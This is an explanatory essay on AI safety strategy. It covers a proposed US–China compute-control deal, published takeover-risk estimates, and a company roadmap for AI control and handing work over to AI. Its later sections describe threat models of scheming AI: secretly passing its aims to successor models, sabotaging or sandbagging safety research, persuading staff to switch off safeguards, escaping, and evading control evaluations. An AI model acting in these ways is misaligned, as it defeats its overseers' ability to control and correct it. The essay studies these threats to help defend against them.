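The two governments don't trust each other, so Plan A has them regulate specialised chips, which they can count. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of these chips, only a few factories make them, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide.

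Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the deal in three steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China first tell chip makers to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check compliance. They then track down the chips already in use. Finally, they put almost all chips, old and new, into licensed data centres that both sides can audit.

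Alexander writes that the two countries could find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario itself, the figure is slightly different: by the end of the first year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. In Hamamoto's account of how they get there, companies that have bought chips equivalent to more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s, worth about $100 million, declare them first. About 1% of the world's computing power can't be located from sales records, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners had retired the chips. Investigators find half of that with satellite images, and governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who declares the rest.

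The team is less sure than these numbers suggest. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

Large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029, while inspectors fit data centres with devices that detect training. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles. Developers must avoid an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. They publish almost everything about how they train their models. As a result, companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, and no single company or government controls all the best AI. If the deal fails, governments must still be able to destroy the computing power added since it was made.

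From 2030 to 2035, the plan relies mainly on larger training runs to improve AI, rather than on better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. The two countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities until AI matches the top human experts in every field, then pause. During the pause, vast numbers of these AI systems work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres, while AI from other companies and countries monitors them. By 2040 people trust the systems enough to continue carefully toward superintelligence.

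Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, but Alexander gives several reasons to end it within a decade or two. Arms control agreements tend to break down, and New START, the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might reach superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware too small to track.

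### What companies would have to do

Plan A would demand far more of companies than Bowman's checklist or Hobbhahn's two layers. Companies would have to declare their chips, stop training during the first pause, and keep the data centres that serve customers separate from those that do research. Customers would keep their privacy, but companies would have to publish the activity logs of their training data centres, including how they designed each model and which alignment methods they used. Plan A would thus make Anthropic publish the key research findings that Bowman wanted it to protect.

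The top companies would lose most of their lead because dozens of others would catch up. They could still invent new algorithms, but an international body called the Consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. American companies would build their new data centres in Mongolia for enforcement reasons. Fees for computing power and robots would pay for a dividend to every American adult, because by then AI would have taken most jobs.

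*AI 2040 transparency plan* compares full publication with publishing redacted research, keeping algorithms secret, and banning large-scale AI research. Of these, full publication allows the best-informed public debate about whether a system is safe, but it means giving up any attempt to keep algorithms from hostile states.

Publication could also help someone build dangerous AI outside the monitored data centres. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers would discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict AI research much as they restrict research on radar and nuclear weapons. Someone replied that Plan A makes significant attempts to slow progress on algorithms, and another reader estimated that about 90% of such progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Controlling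 data centres still won't be enough if the important discoveries turn out to need little computing power. Kokotajlo said he was open to stricter rules if there was enough political will, but he worried that limits on what researchers could say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

Companies could start preparing before any deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they should set up divisions to build verification devices and tools for auditing data centres without exposing private data. The first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total and might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. These costs are small compared with what companies would lose by giving up their secrets and their lead.

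### The estimates of takeover risk

Greenblatt originally put the risk of AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. By July 2026 he had raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19% and left Plan D at about 45%. His estimates therefore imply that Plan A would remove 58% of the risk under Plan D, down from 84%.

He explained that the benefit depends heavily on how well governments carry out the agreement, and on how robust and focused their political will is. He thinks a nearly ideal Plan A would have about half the risk of the typical one, close to his original 7%. He also changed his definitions to match *AI 2040*, so some of the difference may come from what he now counts as Plan A.

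A campaign that moved 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would cut the total risk of takeover by 0.10 × (45 − 7) = 3.8 percentage points on the old figures and by 0.10 × (45 − 19) = 2.6 points on the new ones.

80,000 Hours reported in July that the authors saw a 5–20% chance of Plan A or something like it. The version of the scenario that Hamamoto read in October gives 3–15%. By then Kokotajlo had changed his own estimate at least once, according to Lawfare's introduction to an interview with him.

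Lifland is more pessimistic than Greenblatt about every plan for which both have published figures. The risks below are 100% minus his estimated chance of avoiding a takeover, assuming the United States attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range of opinion among five of the authors.

| Plan | Risk of AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
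| A | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

By Lifland's estimates, shifting 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A cuts takeover risk by 4.7 points, while shifting them to Plan C cuts it by 1.5. A campaign for Plan C would have to shift about 31 points to reduce risk as much. Such a campaign could still be the better choice for someone who can influence a company but not a government.

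Some people think even these estimates are too hopeful about Plan A. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a shutdown, thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and carry on regardless. He thinks Plan A would be useful mainly as a chance to gather evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

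All of these figures are personal judgements. Nobody can check them against past cases or by running each plan and comparing the results. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

Greenblatt's and Lifland's estimates of takeover risk under Plan D differ by 30 percentage points, more than the 26 points by which Greenblatt thinks Plan A would reduce the risk. Both think Plan A is much safer than Plan D, but they wrote the scenario together, so their agreement is weak evidence.

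The worked example also assumes that a Plan A won by a campaign would be as good as the average Plan A. Governments that barely agree to a deal may inspect carelessly or give up early. If such a deal carried a 30% risk of takeover, shifting 10 points of probability from Plan D to it would cut the total risk by 1.5 points instead of 2.6, on Greenblatt's figures.

The estimates can therefore help an advocate decide whether a deal is worth pursuing even if it is unlikely to be reached, but they are too rough to help choose between two campaigns with similar expected benefits. A company also can't use them to justify calling its own plan safe, since even the lowest estimate of takeover risk is 7%.

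### Political will as something people can change

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, objects that the scheme treats political will as fixed when people can increase it. He thinks the main obstacle to AI safety is now a lack of political will, not of research. When Greenblatt revised his estimate, Segerie replied that how well governments carry out a deal probably depends largely on the political will behind it. If so, a good campaign would make Plan A both more likely and safer, and the worked example would understate the campaign's value.

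His evidence is that companies and governments don't do even the easy things that researchers already recommend. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, in the nonprofit SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management. A company that copied the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored 59%. Segerie's think tank also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. About 7% raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1% discussed human extinction or anything comparable.

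Segerie wants safety advocates to reach the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs will decide what governments do, and to meet them repeatedly, because one conversation rarely changes anyone's mind. He cites an estimate that American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher. As an example of what one person can do, he describes a campaigner in Canada who brought together members of parliament from several parties and prompted hearings on superintelligence.

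Segerie acknowledges that his think tank does this kind of work, which gives him an interest in the conclusion. One commenter doubted that current best practices would be enough even if companies adopted them all. Segerie agreed that they might not be, but said people would find out by adopting them. Richard Ngo, who advised on *AI 2040*, has argued that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can backfire by pushing people into racing or founding new AI companies. Segerie thinks campaigners now have enough concrete proposals to avoid this.

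Campaigners could instead wait for a frightening incident, but Segerie thinks an incident changes policy only if officials already understand what it means. Some researchers had expected evidence of a model deceiving its trainers to be enough to stop development, but when Anthropic published such evidence, experts argued about whether it counted.

The AI Futures Project doesn't treat political will as entirely fixed either, since it published Plan A partly to raise people's expectations of politicians. Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. Segerie would add that someone has to explain the plan to officials before the crisis.

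### Whether either government would agree

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects objections from many readers who thought neither the United States nor China would ever sign. One critic thought China might accept equality with the United States but never a deal that kept it behind. Another agreed and added that the United States would insist on staying ahead. If they are right, no deal would satisfy both countries.

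Alexander answers that China is losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie. That makes it more plausible that China would agree, but it also gives the United States a reason to refuse. Kokotajlo argues that the leading country also has reasons to want a deal. He thinks that under current conditions a country's AI would more likely than not turn on it, which its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do. A president or company in control of superintelligence could also end American democracy. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together closely during the Second World War, even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project.

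Mowshowitz accepts that a deal would be hard to reach, but notes that many agreements looked impossible until the parties signed them. He gives the example of the Covid pandemic, when governments adopted lockdowns and enormous cash payments that had seemed unthinkable weeks earlier. This is a reason not to rule out Plan A, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely the plan is.

Kokotajlo now prefers a different order, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it. He thinks this would slow China too, since Chinese progress largely builds on American work. The United States could begin without waiting for China, but American politicians would have to accept a slowdown before China had promised anything.

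Even willing governments would need a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has no procedure for making decisions, although it explains in detail how each side would monitor the other. Replying to the post, one of the scenario's authors said the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought a loose arrangement would be a significant improvement. He offered to adopt a better one if somebody designed it. Until then, two nuclear powers could disagree over whether a model is safe and have no agreed way to settle the matter.

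### What happens if the deal collapses

Plan A could make a later race much faster, as Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under the deal, software progress pauses from about 2030, but the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold increases, so if the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast (5 × 5). If it failed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

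A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* replied that computing power isn't the only limit. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips won't shorten it. The estimate of less than a day is probably too extreme, but even an explosion lasting a month or two would leave people little time to react.

The plan's defence is mutually assured compute destruction. China would build its new data centres in Canada, within easy reach of the American military, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, within reach of China's. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres. One critic could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country.

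Davidson doubts that the other side would go through with it. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own in return. To stop either side from quickly rebuilding, the two would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would also end up further behind, because in 2040 it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much in the older stockpiles that would survive. Its leaders might prefer to join the race. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval, but this would mean trusting AI with military force during a period meant for finding out whether people can trust it.

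He leans toward starting with the opposite approach, in which governments ban new computing power and let software improve slowly. If the deal then failed, there would be less hardware for a race. The disadvantages are that software advances are more likely to leak to secret projects, and that smaller models with better algorithms may reason in ways people can't read. He argues that governments could add computing power later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing data centres. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favoured a similar plan and thought limits on computing power might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

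How much this problem matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were almost certain to kill everyone anyway, making it faster would change little. If the risk were only 10% and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could make things much worse. Davidson still supports the basic logic of Plan A and expects it to reduce the risk of AI takeover overall.

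### Forecast and aspiration

Ngo also criticised the scenario's presentation, calling it an optimistic forecast and saying readers can't easily tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind similarly objected that blending description, prediction and values into one detailed story can make it seem more coherent than it is (quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*).

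The authors reply that Plan A will obviously never happen exactly as written, but that working through it is still useful. They recommend carrying out Plan A, and the effects they describe are what they predict would follow. They wrote it as a story because they think most AI policy proposals stop looking plausible when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

The two are still hard to separate. The American government in the story makes only good decisions by design, while other countries act in their own interests. The story therefore shows what a wise government might achieve, but not what one that makes ordinary mistakes would. Greenblatt's 19% allows for some of those mistakes, so it is a better guide than the story's happy ending.

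Readers who don't expect superintelligence soon object that Plan A would impose controls on chips and research to prevent something that isn't about to happen. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doesn't know whether they are right. He suggests that both camps agree now on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them much more open to a slowdown. Stein-Perlman similarly advises companies to choose their warning signs in advance. Mowshowitz likes Buterin's idea in theory but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, because AI developers have already passed many points that people once called red lines.

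## The Plan C roadmap: how a leading company would spend a lead of 1 to 12 months

Plan C depends on how well the leading company uses a short lead. In an alignment roadmap published in 2026 as a supplement to *AI 2040*, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project describe how the company might use that lead. They call the roadmap a very rough draft, closer to internal research notes than to a finished product.

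The roadmap assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and that a rival, American or foreign, could overtake it within 1 to 12 months. The company's leaders are willing to make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. But they are inclined to continue development, and would accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning. The plan would also apply if the US government regulated AI companies as strictly as it could without losing to China.

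Greenblatt and Larsen write that AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan, which fits Lifland's estimate of a 60% risk under Plan C. The company would sometimes go ahead despite a substantial risk because it thought its rivals posed a greater one, and it might never learn how large either risk was. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect real companies to act much less sensibly than the one in the roadmap.

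### Three thresholds and four phases

The roadmap divides the company's work into phases based on how capable its models are. The first threshold is initial transformative AI, which more than triples the productivity of AI research labour or can do virtually everything that a fairly senior research engineer at the company could do remotely in early 2025.

The handoff minimum (Min-H) is the lowest level of general capability at which a company could hand over to AI, provided it also aligned the AI and filled any narrow gaps in its abilities. AI at this level can at least automate AI research and the continuing technical work on safety. The threshold depends only on capability, so a scheming model can reach it too.

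The control limit, or Max-C, is the highest level at which AI control still works. Above it, either the safeguards can't reliably contain the AI, or they are too burdensome for the useful work the company gets. The authors expect the control limit to be higher than the handoff minimum, but they aren't sure.

| Phase | When it begins | What the company mainly does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | Develops safety methods while AI is too weak to pose a major existential risk directly or to transform safety research |
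| Mitigation and elicitation | At initial transformative AI | Contains AI that might be scheming, and gets as much good safety work out of it as possible |
| Pause | By default, at the handoff minimum | Stops making its models generally more capable, and spends most of its lead on preparing for handoff |
| After handoff | When the company hands over | Leaves the overall strategy to its AI systems |

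The leading companies may already have finished the preparation phase. If Redwood Research is right that doubling the pace of progress takes a fivefold speed-up in researchers' work, METR's November estimate implies that Anthropic has passed the threshold of a threefold speed-up. But at the low end of METR's range, where models improve only 1.3 times as fast, the same relationship implies a speed-up of about 1.8, which is below the threshold. Greenblatt's private estimate, made by August 2026, was also well below it, at 1.7.

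The handoff minimum is even harder to estimate. Larsen is 80% confident that AI will be speeding up AI research by 5 to 100 times when it reaches this minimum. The speedup at that point depends heavily on how evenly AI improves. If AI is excellent at programming but poor at the conceptual side of safety research, it will reach the minimum late, when AI research is already moving extremely fast.

### How much AI would speed up safety research

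Safety research takes labour, computing power and judgement, and AI mostly adds labour. Greenblatt and Larsen expect it to add less labour to safety than to making models more capable, because safety researchers are less sure what they are looking for and find it harder to check whether they have found it. In one of the roadmap's estimates, the speed-up in safety research is the speed-up in AI research labour raised to the power of 0.6. The last column below shows how much lower the results would be with an exponent of 0.3.

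| Speed-up in AI research labour | Speed-up in safety research (exponent 0.6) | With an exponent of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (initial transformative AI) | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 15 times (AI that codes better than any person) | 5.1 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times (top of Larsen's range for the handoff minimum) | 16 times | 4.0 times |

The roadmap puts the average speed-up in safety research between the 3-fold and 15-fold milestones at about three times. This matches the formula, which gives 3.1 for a 6.7-fold speed-up, the midpoint between the two milestones on a multiplicative scale. The roadmap predicts that safety research will fall somewhat further behind above 15-fold, so the figure of 16 is probably too high.

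AI's uneven abilities give some reason to think 0.6 is too high as well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person years or even decades, as long as the results are easy to check with few resources and the work needs few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, it predicted a task length of only hours or days. The Anthropic agents that beat human researchers in August 2026 were also working on alignment failures that people already knew how to measure.

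Much of safety research isn't like that. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. AI can suggest ways to make a question precise, but a person still has to judge whether the precise version captures the original worry. Africa thought in March 2026 that this was unlikely to change within 18 months, in which case faster programming will soon stop helping much.

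Greenblatt and Larsen have similar worries about AI sabotaging its safety work because it is scheming, or simply aiming for whatever reviewers approve of. AI is also quite good at producing philosophy that sounds valid but isn't, and training has fewer reliable signals for correcting this than for correcting code. But safety research probably gains more from extra labour than capabilities research does, because it depends less on computing power. Plentiful AI labour could therefore narrow the gap between the two.

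### Why the company should pause at the handoff minimum

Clymer thought a responsible developer should slow down at some point after AI had tripled the speed of its research, but he found it hard to say when. Greenblatt and Larsen would have the company continue to the handoff minimum by default and pause there. A reader who summarised the roadmap found their explanation unclear and tried to reconstruct it. In this reconstruction, the company's lead gives it a limited number of months, and a month of safety research achieves more when the AI helping with it is more capable. Pausing later also lets the company study models closer to the ones it eventually has to make safe.

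The company can't spend its whole lead on the pause, because its AI systems will need some of it after handoff. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Greenblatt guesses that AI systems with a good start would have more than a 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month.

Suppose the company is six months ahead and keeps one month in reserve, leaving five for the pause. If it pauses when AI research labour is 3 times as productive, it gets the equivalent of about 10 months of ordinary safety research (5 × 1.9). If it waits until labour is 15 times as productive, it gets about 25 months (5 × 5.1). With an exponent of 0.3, the figures are about 7 and 11 months, so waiting still helps but much less. A company that is only one month ahead, the bottom of the roadmap's range, would have no time left to pause.

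According to the reader's reconstruction, this argument also needs an unstated assumption that the risk before the handoff minimum is fairly low as long as the company uses AI control. If an earlier model escapes or corrupts the company's research, the extra months are useless. The attack by OpenAI's agents that Amodei described is a reason to check this assumption.

### When to stop earlier or later

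The roadmap gives three reasons for slowing down before the handoff minimum:

- Control stops working sooner. Continuing would then add a substantial risk of takeover along the way. Greenblatt and Larsen nevertheless think the total risk in Plan C is probably lowest if the company accepts some of this danger, because it saves time for making handoff safe.
- The company has a large lead. It can pause early and still have enough time left at the handoff minimum, though a lead that large is unlikely in Plan C.
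- Security is bad. If American companies coordinate well and China advances mainly by using leaked American models and algorithms, slowing down early costs almost nothing, because China slows down too. American companies might then match the speed China could reach by itself, perhaps without ever pausing completely.

Most of the reasons to continue past the handoff minimum depend on things going unusually well. For example, the company might be able to control AI above that level and find that its safety research is limited by the AI's abilities. The Plan C roadmap says the research is more likely to be limited by people. A smarter AI could produce results faster, but the company would have to hold it back until its staff understood the results well enough to know they were correct.

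The company might also have a method it is confident will prevent scheming in more capable models, but still have other work to do on handoff. It would then make sense to use better models for that work. Or it might have given up on handoff and need more capable AI for something else, such as helping the government hold back rivals.

In Plan D, the company trains more capable models whatever its safety staff want. A desperate safety team may have to wait for those models before it can finish even basic preparations for handoff.

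A company that wants to continue can easily persuade itself that one of these conditions holds. Redwood Research warns that companies will be biased toward making their models more capable, possibly using safety as an excuse, and toward delaying handoff because it sounds more frightening than building a slightly better model. Greenblatt therefore favours a strong default of handing over close to the minimum.

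### Handing over on purpose

Greenblatt and Larsen would end the pause when another month would add more risk from rivals than it would remove by making handoff safer. The company would have reason to pause longer if it found new signs of scheming, or to end the pause sooner if rivals sped up. It would have to guess when to end the pause, because it probably won't know how much of its lead the AI systems will need.

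Greenblatt mostly dismisses the objection to handing over near the minimum that smarter AI could finish the remaining work faster. He argues that people will need at least a few months to make handoff safe, so the company would save little time if the AI then worked 500 times as fast as a person instead of 20 times. AI systems close to the minimum could also decide for themselves whether to build a more capable successor and defer to it. They could do the equivalent of a very long period of human study on that question, which people in a hurry could not.

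The authors expect companies to do worse in practice. They expect a company to make its models too capable too quickly, and to hand over too late because its staff want to stay involved. The company may never decide to hand over, and its models may pass the thresholds while people become too slow to follow what is happening.

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft posted for feedback, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. A company can do either or both. Managers who approve every proposal from AI systems they can no longer check have kept the decisions but handed over much of the trust. Under the roadmap, the company would measure its thresholds and hand over deliberately, once that is better than the alternatives.

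### What happens after handoff

Handoff leaves the race unresolved. The AI systems have to keep their successors aligned while improving them fast enough to stay ahead of less careful rivals, or else find a way to slow those rivals down. The roadmap sketches four ways in which this could end without anyone building a misaligned superintelligence:

- The AI systems find a way to align much more capable AI and share it with competitors. This works if the method is cheap enough for competitors to want it, and leads to a world with many aligned AI systems.
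- The leader outruns everyone else. It may have to if alignment remains expensive, because competitors in a hurry won't pay for it. But the leader has to pay for it too, which slows it down.
- Governments stop the competitors, either by banning them from building such AI or by requiring everyone to use the expensive alignment methods.
- The leader stops its competitors by sabotage. In the extreme case, the company takes over the world.

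A company that took over the world might prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, but its own takeover would be one of the catastrophes that Clymer's plan is meant to prevent. So even if the company hands over to AI systems that obey it, the result may be bad for everyone else. The AI systems would also need good judgement on difficult philosophical questions. One *AI 2040* author has agreed that this may be very hard to achieve and won't necessarily happen by default, and has said he wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

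### The dangers before handoff

Greenblatt and Larsen decide which safeguards matter most by considering what a misaligned AI would want. Much more powerful AIs will eventually run factories and armies and advise politicians. The aims of these AIs will depend on how the previous generation of AIs trained and tested them. An AI that wants lasting influence therefore has good reason to stay in the company's data centres and shape the next generation.

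The top-ranked danger in the Plan C roadmap is that the company's AI secretly passes its own aims on to future models. The second is that the AI sabotages safety research or deliberately does it badly, so the company hands over to a system it wrongly believes is aligned. The third is that the AI gains so much influence over staff that they switch off safeguards on its behalf.

The Plan C roadmap ranks escape fourth, whereas Hobbhahn treated theft and escape as threats that could ruin everything else. An AI that escapes the company leaves most of its computing power behind. It would need help from another AI project, a huge amount of stolen computing power, or a way to cause a catastrophe with very little computing power. The company would still have to protect its models, which is the roadmap's first security priority.

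A company could therefore have very good defences against outsiders and still fail. To prevent the higher-ranked dangers, it has to make sure no AI agents run unmonitored on its own machines and check the work its AI does on the next model.

### Three ways of testing progress

The roadmap relies on methods that the company can repeatedly test and improve. Its main aims are keeping AI under control, avoiding scheming, and preparing for handoff. It uses a different kind of test for each aim, and building good tests may be most of the work.

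Control evaluations measure whether the company's safeguards would hold if a model tried to get past them. They depend on the model's capabilities rather than its goals, which the authors think makes control easier to test and improve than the other two aims.

To learn how to avoid scheming, researchers study what the roadmap calls misalignment analogies, which are models that they have deliberately made to resemble a scheming AI in some way. With low confidence, the authors divide the expected value of this work among three types:

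- AI that really does scheme, whether ordinary training produced it or researchers arranged the training to make scheming more likely (three sixths).
- AI that resembles a schemer only in its structure (two sixths). One experiment used a model that gave politically conservative opinions only when it was confident that the user was conservative. It wasn't scheming, but like a schemer it behaved differently depending on who it thought was watching.
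- AI that researchers have trained or told to act like a schemer (one sixth).

Researchers would learn the most from real schemers, but these models are hard to study because they try to avoid detection. Researchers can produce imitation schemers at will, but a treatment that works on them may have no effect on a real one.

In behavioural tests, the company gives the AI realistic work and observes what it does, to judge whether handoff would go well. Some of the most important work is hard to check, so one proposal is to use tasks whose answers people know but the AI doesn't. For example, the company could see whether an AI rediscovers unpublished safety research, or whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 2005 comes up with strategic ideas that look good in hindsight. The AI could also design a rocket without testing it, and people could then test whether it works.

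The company would train its models on some of these tests and hold back others from different subject areas to see whether the improvement carries over. The tests have to be very accurate, or the AI may learn to pass them instead of learning to do the work. The company also learns little from them if the AI is scheming, or if it behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. Someone outside the company could tamper with the AI's training so that it secretly serves them, and this might not show up in the tests either.

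Training AI to do well on such hard tasks is capabilities research, and could speed up the race. But the company needs these abilities for handoff, and improving them directly might allow it to hand over to an AI that is less capable in general. The roadmap recommends this work only if it is done with care.

### What the company does if the tests fail

A test method can fail in three ways. The company may know that it doesn't work. The method may work, but too slowly for the company to improve its models enough in the time available. Or it may seem to work when it doesn't, so the company has no reason to change its approach. Some protection would remain even then, because control can still limit the harm if the work on scheming has failed, and a model that isn't scheming is less dangerous if control has failed.

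If control evaluations show that the safeguards will fail before the company reaches the handoff minimum, the company can pause earlier or accept more risk. The roadmap also describes a gamble in which the company gives up control early, hopes that its AI isn't scheming, and uses the resources this frees to prepare for handoff. It says this might be reasonable if the company would otherwise have almost no time. However, avoiding scheming is probably most of the difficulty of handoff, and the gamble assumes that part is already solved.

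If work on deliberately misaligned models doesn't carry over to models that become misaligned on their own, the company needs methods it has good reason to trust without testing them on real schemers. The Plan C roadmap describes readable reasoning as the most promising, provided the AI can't scheme without writing out its thoughts.

Without working behavioural tests, the company can't judge whether its AI is good enough at the work that nobody can check. It could look for another kind of test, or use methods it trusts for other reasons. It could also give up on handoff, but then it would need a different way out of the race.

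The tests might also catch a model scheming. The company should then reconsider how it uses the model, tell the public, and keep records that outsiders can verify, since rival companies and governments may suspect it of staging the incident. It should use the evidence to argue for Plan A. But Greenblatt and Larsen think the government might well remain unconvinced or fail to organise a slowdown. They want the company to prepare for the possibility that it will repeatedly catch its models scheming and deploy them anyway.

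The Plan C roadmap leaves open whether a company that catches a model behaving badly should train it not to do so again. Such training might only make the model harder to catch. It may still be worth doing if the company is rushed and has few other protections, or if it has many different ways of detecting bad behaviour and the training would weaken only one of them.

### Dividing the research effort

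For the preparation phase and the mitigation and elicitation phase, the roadmap divides safety research into six areas:

- Control, which covers research on safeguards and putting them in place. Ordinary security against human attackers is separate.
- Misalignment analogies, including the use of misaligned models to show other people the risk.
- Elicitation and preparation for handoff. This work aims to make AI more useful for safety research, particularly where the answers are hard to check. It might include offering a misaligned AI incentives to cooperate.
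- Other science. This is a broad category that includes interpretability, the welfare of AI systems, and ways of making a model's written reasoning more faithful to its real reasons.
- Buying time for further safety work.
- Measuring and demonstrating what AI can do, so that governments and other companies understand the situation.

The roadmap gives less attention to defending the rest of the world against dangerous AI, for instance through better biological and cyber defences. Clymer's plan does the same, for much the same reason. As handoff approaches, more of the effort goes into preparing for it.

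Their division for the mitigation and elicitation phase assumes that the company hasn't caught its models scheming but can't rule it out. It also assumes that the models no longer reason entirely in words that people can read, and that researchers have only a weak method for translating the hidden reasoning. Control is assumed to be basically working, after a somewhat messy evaluation, and brain emulation to have proved unviable. Finally, the division assumes that the US government is willing to act aggressively against less safe developers and to slow down for safety if there is a lead. The authors consider this last condition plausible but not necessarily typical. Without such support, the company would have more reason to spend effort on winning it.

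### Buying more time

A lead of a few months is so short that extending it may help more than using it well. From the mitigation and elicitation phase onward, the roadmap prioritizes using AI labour to gain time, as Greenblatt had already urged in his reply to Bowman. The company can persuade governments to accept greater sacrifices for a delay, reduce the sacrifices a delay requires of them, or gain time directly.

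Better verification could do the most to make an agreement less burdensome. AI could help design chips with built-in controls, search for secret projects, and develop ways to prove how a data centre uses its chips. It could also inspect a company's private records and report only whether the company had kept to the agreement. The leading company could use AI it doesn't fully trust for much of this work, because people can check the results or have one team try to break what another has built.

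The roadmap also lists military research, such as work on missiles and drones that could destroy data centres, as a way for a country to keep its lead without racing. It acknowledges that this research is dangerous, for the usual reasons and because a misaligned AI might take control of the weapons. The research could also make Plan A harder to reach if China saw the weapons as preparation for an attack.

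AI may not help much with some of these tasks until well after it has tripled the productivity of AI research. A company one or two months ahead might run out of time before the work produced useful results. Demonstrations of risk are less demanding, and the company can begin them sooner.

### Ways out other than handoff

If alignment looks too hard, the company can try to reach a good outcome without trusting AI to manage the situation. It might then keep improving its models up to the control limit, because it would need as much help from them as it could safely get.

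One possibility is to emulate human brains on computers. The emulated people could work at the speed of AI, and nobody would have to trust an AI's judgement on questions that are hard to check. The roadmap's guess, given with very low confidence, is that this would take three to five years once fairly powerful AI was available, and that it might eventually cost trillions of dollars and require government powers. A company with a lead of at most 12 months wouldn't have that long. The roadmap describes the idea as very hard in Plan B and almost hopeless in Plan C. It also mentions making adult humans much more intelligent by biological means, but describes this as even more speculative.

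The company could also help its government gain a military advantage with AI that remains under control, and then use that advantage to secure much more time. This would work far better with strong government support, so it fits Plan B more naturally.

The company could also let its rivals overtake it, as in Clymer's self-destruction option, and then pass its safety research on to whichever company eventually hands over to AI. The Plan C roadmap raises the concern that competitors would fail to use the research properly, but warns that a company has a selfish reason to believe this.

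Greenblatt and Larsen think it quite unlikely that a chief executive would agree to fall behind, but they find it plausible that people will look back on doing so as obviously right. They compare it to refusing to take part in the Holocaust, which was right even though the Nazis would have found someone else. The comparison counts against the usual argument for staying in the race, that a less careful company would take the leader's place. But that argument also depends on the leader being able to improve the outcome, and a company that believes it can will not see itself as replaceable.

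## What must hold before safety research is handed to AI systems

Almost every plan relies on AI to do most of the safety research. Bowman wants AI to do a company's safety research, Hobbhahn hopes it will do a century of research in under a year, and the Plan C roadmap ends with the company letting its AI systems decide its strategy. All of these plans fail if the AI does the research badly or dishonestly and nobody notices.

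Three essays examine when a company could justifiably hand safety research to AI systems: Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), and Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026). They share most of their conditions but differ on how long people will keep checking the AI's work.

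### Assistance, reviewed research and full handoff

A company can rely on AI to three degrees. When AI only assists, people choose the questions and make the hard judgements, while AI writes code and runs experiments.

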